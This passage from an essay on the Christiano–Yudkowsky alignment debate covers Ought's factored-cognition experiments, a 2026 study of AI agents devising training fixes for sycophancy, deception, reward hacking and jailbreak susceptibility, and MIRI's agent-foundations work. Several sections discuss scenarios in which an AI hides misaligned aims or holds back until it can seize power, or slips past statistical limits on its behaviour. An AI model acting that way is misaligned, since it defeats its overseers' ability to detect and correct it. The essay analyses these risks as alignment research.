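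In the comments, people discussed where the limit might lie. One sceptic found it plausible that large teams of scientists with a week each could reproduce any human intellectual progress, because a week is long enough to learn what earlier scientists found and add to it. But the sceptic doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week. A defender of the scheme thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break up tasks like Yudkowsky's. If they could, the defender hoped to see good demonstrations within one or two years.

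### Ought's experiments with people

The nonprofit Ought did much of the early testing. Factored cognition is its name for sophisticated thinking that people or models do in many small and mostly independent pieces. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates the idea with a person who has 15 minutes and a computer, and who can give up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes. If every copy can delegate in the same way, there can be up to 10,000 copies at the second level and a million at the third.

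From September to November 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each worked for ten minutes, starting from the notes and code left by the people before them. They started 40 puzzles and solved four, working for 48 hours in total. One of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

This result counts less against factored cognition than it appears to, because 48 hours over 40 puzzles is an average of only 72 minutes each, so many puzzles got no more time than one person would have needed. The players were also new to working this way. Their difficulties are more informative than the score. In the longest chain, a one-line bug remained after 41 people because none of them had time to understand enough of the program to find it. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of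 notes. The same participant made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Ought (2020) then tested whether people can judge an argument when each person sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert argued for it with subclaims and supported each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the steps. The judges saw neither the review nor the rest of the argument. Some estimated how likely a subclaim was given the quotations, and others estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

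Ought collected 2,722 judgments and compared the full arguments with two simpler versions:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The arguments clearly helped the judges. Those who saw only the claim were guessing, and when they had to choose between true and false they were right about only 20 of 51 claims. But the accuracy figures overstate how well the method works. Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates for a step, and the threshold the combined estimate had to reach for the step to pass, after seeing which choices worked best. Even the judges who saw only the claim reach 55% accuracy this way. For the full arguments, the best rule was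 close to letting the most sceptical judge decide. With two other reasonable-looking rules, accuracy fell to 59% and 55%, because different judges gave very different estimates for the same step.

The errors bear directly on the dispute. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers or immature adults. Elsewhere the review makes it clear that they are adults, for instance by mentioning that one is a college graduate, but no short quotation conveys this. Ought describes such cases with two probabilities:

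P(claim | quotation) > 0.6

P(claim | quotation and whole review) < 0.1

Even if every judge were honest and competent, the group would still accept the claim. This is a small, harmless version of what Yudkowsky feared, since the group goes wrong on something that no judge could see. A defender of Christiano can answer that the second expert saw the problem and failed to convey it only because the rules allowed quotations but no explanations. Ought suggested changing that rule and making each step simpler, but had not yet tried either.

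For iterated amplification, the most important question is whether performance keeps improving as the tree of subtasks grows. Ought could not say whether judges did better with subclaims than with quotations alone, and the difference between 65% and 69% on about 50 claims is too small to settle it. The largest arguments averaged about four steps, very far from the 10,000 helpers in the thought experiment, so the experiment provides little evidence for or against improvement in large trees.

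Owain Evans, one of the researchers, briefly summarised the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020). Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's scheme, later commented there that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and asked why no more updates had followed. When two years had passed, a reader also followed up with the defender who had hoped for demonstrations within one or two years. The defender replied that they had probably not materialised, and that progress was reasonable but much slower than hoped.

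Another commenter on Ought's work argued that failures like these settle little because Ought chose experiments that would support a case for safety if they succeeded but would not refute factored cognition if they failed. A vast tree of helpers might still solve a hard textbook exercise that a small group can't, so almost no result with small groups could rule out success with vast trees. That is a fair defence of Ought, but it also means that the test Christiano proposed never really took place.

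### Splitting work between language models

Later researchers used language models instead of people. EleutherAI, an open research group, tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on arithmetic problems with up to three levels of nesting. When the model worked step by step, it got 66% right at one level, 39% at two and 17% at three. When it had to answer immediately, it got 15%, 4% and 2%. Working step by step made the model much more accurate at every level, but its accuracy still fell quickly as the nesting got deeper.

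There is a simple reason to expect this. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and the answer needs all n of them, then

P(whole answer right) = pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 100, pⁿ is about 37%. GPT-3 is very weak by the standards of 2026, so its scores are out of date, but better models would still accumulate errors, just over more steps. A large tree needs some way to catch mistakes, and the film review experiment suggests that a checker who sees only one step will miss some of them.

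By September 2022, Ought had published a Python library and a tutorial for writing programs that combine many calls to a language model. With these tools, people could build much larger trees than volunteers could fill. But the usefulness of such a program doesn't necessarily show whether the combination of calls is aligned, which is the part of Christiano's claim that Yudkowsky was disputing.

### Alignment research by AI agents

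In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied a much more capable group of workers, AI agents, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They did the research in a fellowship program at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and tested whether the agents could invent training methods that make a model behave better without making it less capable. This is close to what Christiano wanted from alignment research in general, although the agents did not use iterated amplification.

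The study covers ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small target model of roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, searched the web, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the model. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising, and they could see each other's methods and results.

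Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that they had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they could not do well by neglecting one. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. Agents were not allowed to train on benchmark data or copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a second copy of Opus 4.8 read their code to enforce this.

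The agents made progress on all ten failures. In each case, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had not been told about. For each failure, the researchers picked the leading method that did best on this hidden benchmark for further tests. These methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all open-ended conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke it. But when the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

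Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 technical AI safety researchers, who had at least a year of experience and two and a half years on average. These researchers had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to find it. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's abilities intact. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs that didn't.

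Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The agents had two days to test ideas, see what went wrong and try again, which the people could not do. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 methods with noisy scores, so it probably owes something to luck. The comparison still supports a division of labour in which people decide what to measure and agents search for methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

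Christiano's side can claim considerable support from this study. He had answered the evolution analogy by arguing that developers, unlike natural selection, would deliberately train for a goal that holds up in new circumstances. The agents' improvement carried over when they trained against varied benchmarks, but not when they trained against only one. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano also expected AI systems to become useful for alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous, and this has now happened on problems with a good score to aim at.

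However, Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks already measure them, and they contrast them with problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Their deception tests check whether a model under pressure will state something it knows to be false. A two-billion-parameter model that stops doing this has improved in a useful way, but it was never able to work out a long plan against its developers, so the result is little evidence about a system that could. The hidden benchmark and the audits also test behaviour, so a capable system that behaves well in training for the wrong reasons could pass them.

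Each time an agent tried a new method, it started a fresh session and knew its earlier work only from a file of notes. So the agents solved a problem that many programmers in Ought's relay experiment could not solve, that of handing over work. But in each session the agent could see the whole task and had a survey of the relevant research, so the study does not test whether helpers can work on a task without seeing all of it.

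It also had the outside score that Yudkowsky thought amplification lacked. The benchmarks scored the agents much as the rules of Go score AlphaGo, though less exactly, because a language model grades the answers in some of them. Without such a score, somebody has to judge the research itself. In a discussion about automating alignment research, one commenter pointed out that a person can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing a specific important idea, but learns nothing from its claim that nothing is missing. The author under discussion replied that all research has this problem and that companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve it. That seems right for research that experiments can test, but the author conceded that the parts of alignment closer to philosophy would be harder to evaluate.

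### The first critical attempt

Even if researchers had many more results like these, all of them good, Yudkowsky would still doubt that they reveal enough about a system capable of killing everyone. Yudkowsky (2016) raised this problem early, in response to the suggestion that experience will settle which problems are hard. He was nervous about whether anyone could test the disagreement before it mattered. If simple systems behaved badly, an optimist could say that better prediction would fix the problem, and even if the optimist was right, the world might end first.

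Yudkowsky's 2022 list, "AGI Ruin", gives the full argument. Scientists usually solve hard problems by trying something, seeing it fail and trying again. But if an unaligned system is powerful enough to kill everyone, nobody survives to learn from the failure. Developers therefore have to train systems at a capability level where mistakes are survivable, and the alignment they achieve there has to hold at a level where they could not test it. He thinks most of the danger comes from this, and says that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

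He adds that weaker systems may not have the problems that matter. For example, a system can change its behaviour to look more aligned than it is only once it understands enough about its developers. Nobody knows how early this will appear compared with the other problems of superintelligence. If it appears about halfway through, about half of the problems will first show up in systems that may already be hiding their misalignment. Researchers could try to provoke these problems early in a laboratory. For this to be enough, they would have to foresee all of the problems, reproduce them realistically, and find solutions that still work when the real ones arrive.

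Yudkowsky admits that the "half" is a guess made in ignorance. The exact number matters little because the argument depends only on some serious problems appearing late.

Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn about it from experiments and failures beforehand. He accuses Yudkowsky of switching between the claim that they get only one critical try and the claim that they can't learn beforehand. This is slightly unfair, because "AGI Ruin" says that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. The two disagree about how much of that information will still apply to stronger ones, and Christiano thinks it could be a lot. Researchers already have problems they can work on and fail at: toy versions of alignment failures, standards for understanding networks that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions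 they can't yet answer.

His reply about deceptive behaviour is more specific. Researchers can study a system that tries to look aligned before such a system is dangerous. If they fail to solve deception, they die whether or not it was hiding other problems. If they solve it, they can see those problems and study them next. So he argues that the hidden problems don't make the overall chance of success much worse. I find this convincing only if a solution to deception lasts. If it works at one level of capability and stops working at the next without anyone noticing, researchers will believe they can see the remaining problems when they can't.

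Christiano also doubts that the dangerous system will arrive without visible predecessors. Yudkowsky's stories often feature an AI that conceals its abilities while it waits for an opportunity. But developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, and gradient descent selects against a system that holds back. Christiano expects that by the time an AI can design molecular machines, developers will have seen others do things only slightly less impressive. This is a good reason to think developers will notice rising ability, but they could still miss bad motives, since a system can do its best work on every task while it waits for an opportunity.

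Yudkowsky objects that a system can't learn to build nanotechnology through a million failed attempts, so it would have to carry over skills from safer and cheaper training tasks. Christiano expects early powerful systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large collaborative projects that involve many humans at first. This returns to the question Ought was trying to answer. If the projects work because each participant understands enough of the whole, people will have many chances to notice that something is wrong. If they work without anyone understanding the whole, Yudkowsky's objection about Hessian-free optimisation also applies to them.

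One commenter on "AGI Ruin" proposed a procedure based on the case for gradual progress. Developers would give each new system slightly more autonomy, longer tasks and higher stakes than the last, and use the previous system to supervise the new one closely before giving it any power. Good behaviour would then have to generalise only to slightly different conditions at each step. The commenter cited experiments in which a few thousand examples of following instructions had greatly improved a language model's behaviour on a wide range of tasks. Making the models of that time behave well seemed much easier than teaching them a new skill.

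Another commenter answered that some abilities do not develop gradually. A network learning to multiply may memorise larger and larger times tables, then suddenly find the general method and become able to multiply numbers of almost any length. The earlier network, which knows only a table, is little help in checking the later one. The first commenter agreed that abilities sometimes appear abruptly, but still thought it much safer to raise the stakes gradually than to give a system an unprecedented task. One way to do this was to limit how far each new system's behaviour may differ statistically from that of a system known to be safe. The other commenter worried that such a limit guards against random errors but not against a system looking for a way round it, because a very small change in behaviour, in the right place, could do great harm.

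However small the steps are, one of them takes developers from a system that could not seize power to one that could. The studies by Ought and by Chen and colleagues were all done well below that threshold. Christiano emphasizes that the system just below it is nearly as capable as the one just above, so researchers can learn a lot from studying the weaker one. Yudkowsky thinks crossing the threshold changes what a system has reason to do, because a system with hidden aims gains nothing by acting on them until it can seize power.

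Christiano concedes that alignment differs from most fields, where the makers of a product that doesn't work have to find out why. He expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the scientific problem only somewhat harder but the institutional problem vastly harder, because researchers could learn what they need from experiments and developers could still go ahead without that knowledge.

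## Whether alignment needs a theory of cognition first

Developers can't be sure from experiments on weak systems how the first system strong enough to be dangerous will behave. MIRI's researchers hoped that theory could help them predict this, as the theory of gravity lets engineers plan a flight that nobody has made before. They wanted to know what reasoning and planning consist of before anyone built a machine that did them better than people. Christiano doubted that such a theory would solve the hardest problems and thought researchers would learn more by working on a concrete training scheme.

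### Taylor's case for agent foundations

Taylor's case starts from the idea that when a philosophical question seems hopeless, it often helps to work out what algorithm in the brain would make it seem that way. She calls this a cognitive reduction and gives the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of free will as an example. It can work even on subjects that look messy or subjective, because they may have simple, undiscovered principles behind them.

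Researchers who don't do this tend to hide their confusion inside something they can't examine. If they train a neural network to predict which mathematical statements are true, it may become good at the task. But they still won't know how a reasoner should assign probabilities to statements it hasn't had time to prove, because whatever the network has learned about that is somewhere in its parameters. Taylor therefore expects mainstream AI research to be an inefficient way to learn about the confusing parts of intelligence.

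Her example of a successful reduction is minimax, an idealised method of planning in two-player games. The program assumes that its opponent will always make the best reply, and picks the move that leaves it best off even then:

V(s) = max over my moves a of [ min over replies b of V(s after a and b) ]

where V(s) is the value of position s and the rules give the value of a finished game. People could have found this by watching what they do in their own heads when they play. If a minimax program gives up its queen, it does so because it has found that every reply still lets it win, and a strong human player might give up the queen for the same reason. Taylor hopes for an idealised algorithm of this kind for intelligence in general. Developers who wanted an AI to assist them could then imagine what they would think if they were assisting aliens, and build a system that thinks approximately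 that way. Without such an algorithm they would need some quite different reason to believe that their AI was aligned, and it is hard to imagine what that would be.

In practice, this kind of understanding covers only part of a system like AlphaGo. To play well, AlphaGo needs both a search through possible continuations and a network that estimates which moves are worth searching. People can explain the search much as they explain minimax, but they can't explain the network.

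Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, explains deconfusion as learning to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By the age of 20 he was still not as good a mathematician as they had been, but he was no longer confused, because he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

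He thinks that people who talk about AI are still in the ten-year-old's position. It seems important, for example, that AlphaGo reasons only about a Go board, and that some dangers appear only when a system reasons about the real world. But nobody can say exactly what that means. A hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits is reasoning about the real world, and a chess program is not, even though the program's model of its board is far more accurate. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys such obstacles. For example, an agent has to fit its model of the world inside that world, and its parts may work against each other.

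### Cannonballs and radio leaks

Outsiders often asked what disaster MIRI's mathematics was supposed to prevent. Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) answers with a dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes but neither calculus nor Newton's laws. Beth, who works at a mathematical institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there. Alfonso thinks the pilot can steer.

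In Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem", Beth's institute is trying to learn how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, assuming a perfectly round planet with no air. The cannonball problem stands for MIRI's problem of how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but she works on the problem because anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find it easy, and she is alarmed that nobody can solve it. She also studies how to calculate changing positions from changing accelerations, which we do with calculus. This stands for MIRI's work on logical uncertainty.

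Beth thinks that the chance of reaching the Moon with current ideas is about zero, and that a proof about a rocket in a vacuum might raise it above zero once someone adds steering jets. She does not claim that mathematics could guarantee a safe landing. She also wants ideas precise enough for other people to refute. When she tells designers why their rockets may miss, they say that theirs won't, and their plans are too vague for her to show otherwise. Yudkowsky had much the same complaint about Christiano's scheme.

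*Safety Engineering, Target Selection, and Alignment Theory* (2015), an earlier essay version of the dialogue, states that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because people who don't understand it probably don't understand reasoning well enough to direct a reasoning machine. MIRI was not picturing a particular AI that would cause a catastrophe because the AI lacked the right theory.

The dialogue explains MIRI's choice of problems very well, but it is weak evidence that the choice was right. Yudkowsky's readers know that simple laws of motion exist and that people found them, while nobody knows whether intelligence has similar laws. One commenter pointed out that a theory of motion in space supplies most of what a navigator needs, but a theory of how an AI reasons would still leave people to decide what they want it to do. *An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy* adds that Newtonian mechanics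 was not enough to reach the Moon, since many of the other problems were at least as hard as the theory.

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) makes the case with less metaphor. It starts with an obvious plan, in which people label outcomes good or bad and developers train an AI to produce the good ones. The labels are only a proxy for what people want. Wentworth compares this to a story about a Soviet factory that was rewarded for the number of nails it made and produced tiny, useless ones. When planners rewarded total weight instead, it made huge lumps of steel. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it, and a powerful AI would optimise much harder than the factory did.

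Many people conclude that every measure must fail in this way. Wentworth disagrees, and gives the example of engineers who want to stop a secure device from leaking secrets by radio. They might check that the radio signal has no correlation with the signals inside the device, but this is not enough. Suppose the secret X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks Y = X². The correlation between X and Y is zero, yet an eavesdropper who sees Y = 0 knows the secret exactly. The right quantity is mutual information:

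I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the eavesdropper's uncertainty about the secret, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after they see the leak. In this example I(X; Y) is about 0.92 bits. If the engineers reduce it to zero, no eavesdropper can learn anything from the leak, however clever they are. Wentworth calls a definition that stays accurate under this much optimisation pressure a "True Name". He wants such definitions for concepts including goals, optimisation and corrigibility. With them, people could inspect a trained system for an optimiser with the wrong goal, or train it towards a target that remains valid when optimised.

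Wentworth admits that people sometimes succeed without a precise theory. Shops sold good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets, and the one-time pad, a method of encryption, was obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But he argues that people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, and that with AI they might not find out until too late. That is a good reason to want precise definitions, but mutual information shows only that some everyday ideas have them. Wentworth is unsure whether human values can be defined precisely, and offers corrigibility as a possible substitute.

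### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result of this kind is logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Taylor, published in 2016. It concerns logical uncertainty, such as that of a person who has a machine's blueprint but hasn't worked out what the machine will do.

The idea is to treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each day n, the algorithm sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 dollar for every mathematical sentence φ, and this price is its probability for φ. A share in φ is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Traders are computer programs that look at the prices and buy or sell. Meanwhile a separate program slowly proves theorems, which gradually settles what the shares are worth. The requirement is:

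No trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit the prices P₁, P₂, P₃, …

A trader exploits the prices if, judging by what the theorem prover has established so far, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. "Polynomial time" is the usual mathematical stand-in for "reasonably fast".

Suppose that each day the market prices the claim that a particular digit of π is a 7, and the digit is always too far along for any of the traders to compute. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could sell a share every day. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader would gain around ten cents a share on average, and its profits would grow without limit. If the price stayed at 5 cents, another trader could profit in the same way by buying. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, as long as the digits have no pattern the traders can find.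 The algorithm thus learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a claim that is already either true or false, long before anyone computes the digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that an algorithm can meet the requirement. Their algorithm runs through all the possible traders, limits how much each can lose, and every day looks for prices at which the traders together can make almost no profit. This requirement alone implies that the probabilities eventually become consistent with each other and that the algorithm picks up many kinds of patterns before it can prove them.

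Logical induction gave a better account than anyone had before 2016 of what it would mean to reason well about mathematics under uncertainty. But its guarantees are about the long run, and they don't ensure that the probability it assigns to a particular sentence on a particular day is a good one. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Developers who have trained a network to predict mathematics now have a better idea of what ideal predictions would be like, but they still have no practical way to find out how their network makes its predictions. Soares claims only that logical induction gives "at least a clue" about why people say "probably" in mathematics. He thinks it is relevant because AI systems may reason about mathematics in a similar way.

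Anna Salamon, who was on MIRI's board, said that MIRI got very excited about a result that involved a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering, and even tried to make sure it wasn't dangerous before releasing it. She said that most of MIRI's efforts would have seemed inane to her without the concept of deconfusion.

### Christiano's reply

In his comments on Yudkowsky's document, Christiano agreed that progress on agent foundations "ought to be possible" and would help at least a little. But he did not expect it to make the hardest parts of his own program qualitatively easier. Developers would still have to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, stop a system about as smart as they are from acquiring a hidden optimiser with its own aims, and solve the X-and-only-X problem. For this reason, the work looked to him like procrastination. He also thought that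 people had not tried to solve these problems directly for nearly long enough to give up on doing so.

He thought agent foundations might remove these problems, but only if developers gave up large-scale machine learning altogether, which he considered a very serious handicap.

Solomonoff's idealised learner supports him here. It is as clean a piece of theory as anyone could ask for. It considers every program that might be producing its data and gives a program p of length |p| bits a starting weight of

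w(p) = 2^(−|p|)

so that short programs count for more. Some fairly short programs, however, may describe whole worlds in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could work out that somebody is using their world to make predictions, predict correctly for a while, and then give a false answer when it matters. Taylor accepts this argument and says that an approximation of Solomonoff's method is one way to build an unaligned AI. So a system can have a complete mathematical definition and still contain an optimiser with the wrong aims. Christiano expected that researchers would have to look inside the learner's candidate programs, or find out what makes some of them fail catastrophically, and that either method would probably work on neural networks too. A critic answered that if the ideal learner has this flaw, it is the wrong ideal, and that researchers should replace it instead of patching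 it. That may be right, but they would have to understand the flaw before they could replace it, and Christiano could study the same flaw in systems people already had.

Christiano also argued that MIRI faces a harder version of his own problem. Iterated amplification needs to break thinking into steps that a person can carry out, while MIRI traditionally aimed to break it into steps that people can write down exactly and run on a computer, such as one logical deduction or one adjustment to a probability. A person can follow any such step, so he thought that a solution to MIRI's problem would also solve his, but not the other way round. He granted that MIRI's extra work would give people more reason to trust the result, since they would have specified every step in advance. The critic was not convinced, because a theory of ideal agents might include the instruction "search all the possible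 plans and choose the one that scores highest on your utility function", which is no help to a person who doesn't have a utility function.

Christiano thought that people could leave the first aligned AI to solve most of the problem of trusting a smarter successor. An AI that does what its developers want will also want its successors to do what the developers want. It might be better at designing powerful systems than aligned ones, because capabilities are uneven. But he would be surprised if an AI understood what makes it effective and could not understand what makes its motives good, especially if it wanted to know and had people who could explain it.

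Another researcher replied that the real disagreement was about whether anyone can get a first system that is strong enough for this and known to be aligned. This is the weak point in the argument, because Christiano assumes that someone understands why the first system has good motives. If its developers trained it until it behaved well and never found out why it did, they would have no explanation to give it.

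### Biology and narrow aims

Taylor gives another reason for Christiano's doubts, that good reasoning may be as hard to formalise as biology. Biology has a few large principles, such as evolution, but simple rules don't capture most of it. The history of AI also supports this view. Researchers have often tried to work out how people do something and write down an ideal version, but this has not always produced the most capable systems. Deep learning succeeded by letting systems learn their own rules of reasoning.

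This is good evidence about how to build capable AI, but MIRI did not dispute that point. Soares wrote that humanity can reach AGI without coherent concepts of optimisation, since evolution produced humans without understanding anything, and concluded that people might build something they had no idea how to aim. The comparison with biology counts more against the hope of finding an idealised algorithm. If good reasoning has no short description, Taylor's explanation of why a minimax program gives up its queen will have no equivalent for an AI that can do everything a person can.

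Christiano also doubted that an aligned AI needs most of what MIRI was studying. MIRI often started from an ideal agent with a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, and asked how to make it more realistic. This raises the problems of how such an agent should make decisions and how its goals should carry over when it learns that the world is made of different things than it thought. Christiano wanted an assistant with narrower aims, which would help people get what they want in the near term and leave them able to work out their deeper values later. People may not have a utility function or a decision theory themselves, so an AI might be able to help them without either. Taylor found this important and said it would strongly influence any agent foundations research she did.

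She thought MIRI was wary of the idea because it is vague and because the old problems might return once somebody tried to make it precise. She expected them not to return, and proposed testing this by building toy models of agents that have narrow aims but no proper utility function. She also said she would not be too surprised if the models turned out very messy.

Wei Dai was less optimistic than either side. An assistant with narrow aims leaves people to settle the philosophical questions themselves, and he worried that they would have to do so while superintelligent systems bombarded them with arguments, some of them hostile. He thought that MIRI's answer, an AI that works out what people would want if they knew more, would need decades of research even after somebody had found a promising approach. Narrow aims may therefore only delay the need for theory, though the delay is worth a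 lot if people still control their future at the end of it.

### How to reason where nobody can check the answer

Christiano and MIRI nearly agreed on one problem. Taylor calls a task a learning problem if people could score the AI's answer with less than about two weeks' work. Developers can train a system directly on such tasks. But for many important questions, nobody will know for a long time, if ever, whether an answer was right. People can still reason about some of these questions. Astronomers, for example, make predictions about distant galaxies that nobody can visit, using rules of reasoning they learned much closer to home. So it seems fairly simple rules can carry over from questions with feedback to questions without it.

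Developers could try to get such rules by brute force, searching for systems that do well on small tasks with known answers and hoping that the same systems do well on large ones. But a system with the wrong aims could also do well on the small tasks, which is how the danger in Solomonoff's method arises. If unaligned systems can learn general rules of reasoning this way, an aligned system needs some other way to learn rules that are about as good.

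Christiano mostly accepted this and favoured agent foundations work on the problem, though he would have approached it very differently from MIRI. Taylor thought this agreement was a lot of progress in the overall dispute. She suggested that theorists might find a safe method that is far too slow to use, and that something like Christiano's training scheme could then turn it into a fast system, though she called this picture vague. Demski later made his own attempt to unite the two approaches.

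Chen and colleagues' results do not reduce the need for this, because their benchmarks set up every task as a learning problem in Taylor's sense.

### MIRI's research after 2017

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research alongside agent foundations. Soares described its aims in November 2018: to find an alternative to gradient descent that was just as general but transparent and easier to align, to understand parts of cognition well enough to build them transparently, and to test deeper alignment problems in software. MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell and by default kept the results secret. Soares did not expect the new methods to classify pictures of cats soon. But he thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion before somebody built AGI, and said that nobody there expected the research to end soon.

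A year later MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard, or whether the theory behind it was wrong. He also thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

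That statement is about the search for an alternative to gradient descent. MIRI continued its agent foundations research, and the same update praises two new pieces of it, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism. Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the reasoner's hypotheses. But the leadership had no new plan of its own. According to *MIRI's 2024 End of Year Update* (2024), the institute scaled back its ambitions for alignment research in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy.

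By the start of 2024, MIRI had put policy and communication ahead of research, as its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its staff had expected. The public and politicians had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers predicted AGI in under ten years. Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save the world, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. One colleague dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run and that its experience with agent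 foundations could help in writing safety standards.

The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) praised the team's work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected such research to produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Commenters on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI would drop research that could benefit from the extra time. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership had too little hope for agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he was glad it existed. He added that MIRI still funded some other alignment research. Several former members of the team later applied for funding through a new network and received relatively little.

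Agent foundations research has continued without MIRI. In *Agent Foundations: Not Really Math, Not Really Science* (2025), Alex Altair was still trying to explain what kind of inquiry it is. Mathematicians can prove theorems from axioms that describe nothing real, and scientists can test a theory's predictions. Researchers in agent foundations want their mathematics to be true of real minds, but rarely have an experiment that could show they are wrong.

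### The method and its speed

MIRI's statements about agent foundations are mainly evidence that the research was too slow. In its 2024 explanation, MIRI mentioned only the time available. A MIRI employee who commented on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, speaking only for himself, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. But in the 2020 statement, Soares gave a flaw in the underlying theory as one of three possible explanations and did not rule it out. People outside MIRI can't rule it out either, because MIRI kept most of that work secret.

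But in 2018 Soares defended MIRI's research as a way to understand enough before AGI arrived, and that plan failed. The slow progress is also some evidence for Christiano's suspicion that reasoning has no simple theory to find. This evidence is weak, because very few people were looking and MIRI's entire budget from 2019 to 2023 was between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year. Christiano judged MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility in much the same way.

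MIRI's failure does not show that working on a concrete training scheme is a faster way to reach the understanding MIRI sought, because by 2021 Christiano had identified a way his own scheme could fail.

Soares and Yudkowsky still think that people must understand intelligence before they build powerful AI. According to Bourgon's update, they now also think that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. They want humanity to make people smarter first, for example by running human minds on computers, and leave the problem to those smarter people.

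## Whether an aligned system must match unaligned ones

Making people smarter first and leaving alignment to them would take a long time and would work only if nobody built a dangerous system in the meantime. Christiano assumed instead that some people would build the most capable AI they could, whatever the risk, and concluded that a safe method was of little use unless the systems it produced could keep up with theirs. Before they turned to policy, MIRI's leading researchers wanted a system capable enough to do one very large job, after which it would not have to keep up with other systems.

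### What safety costs

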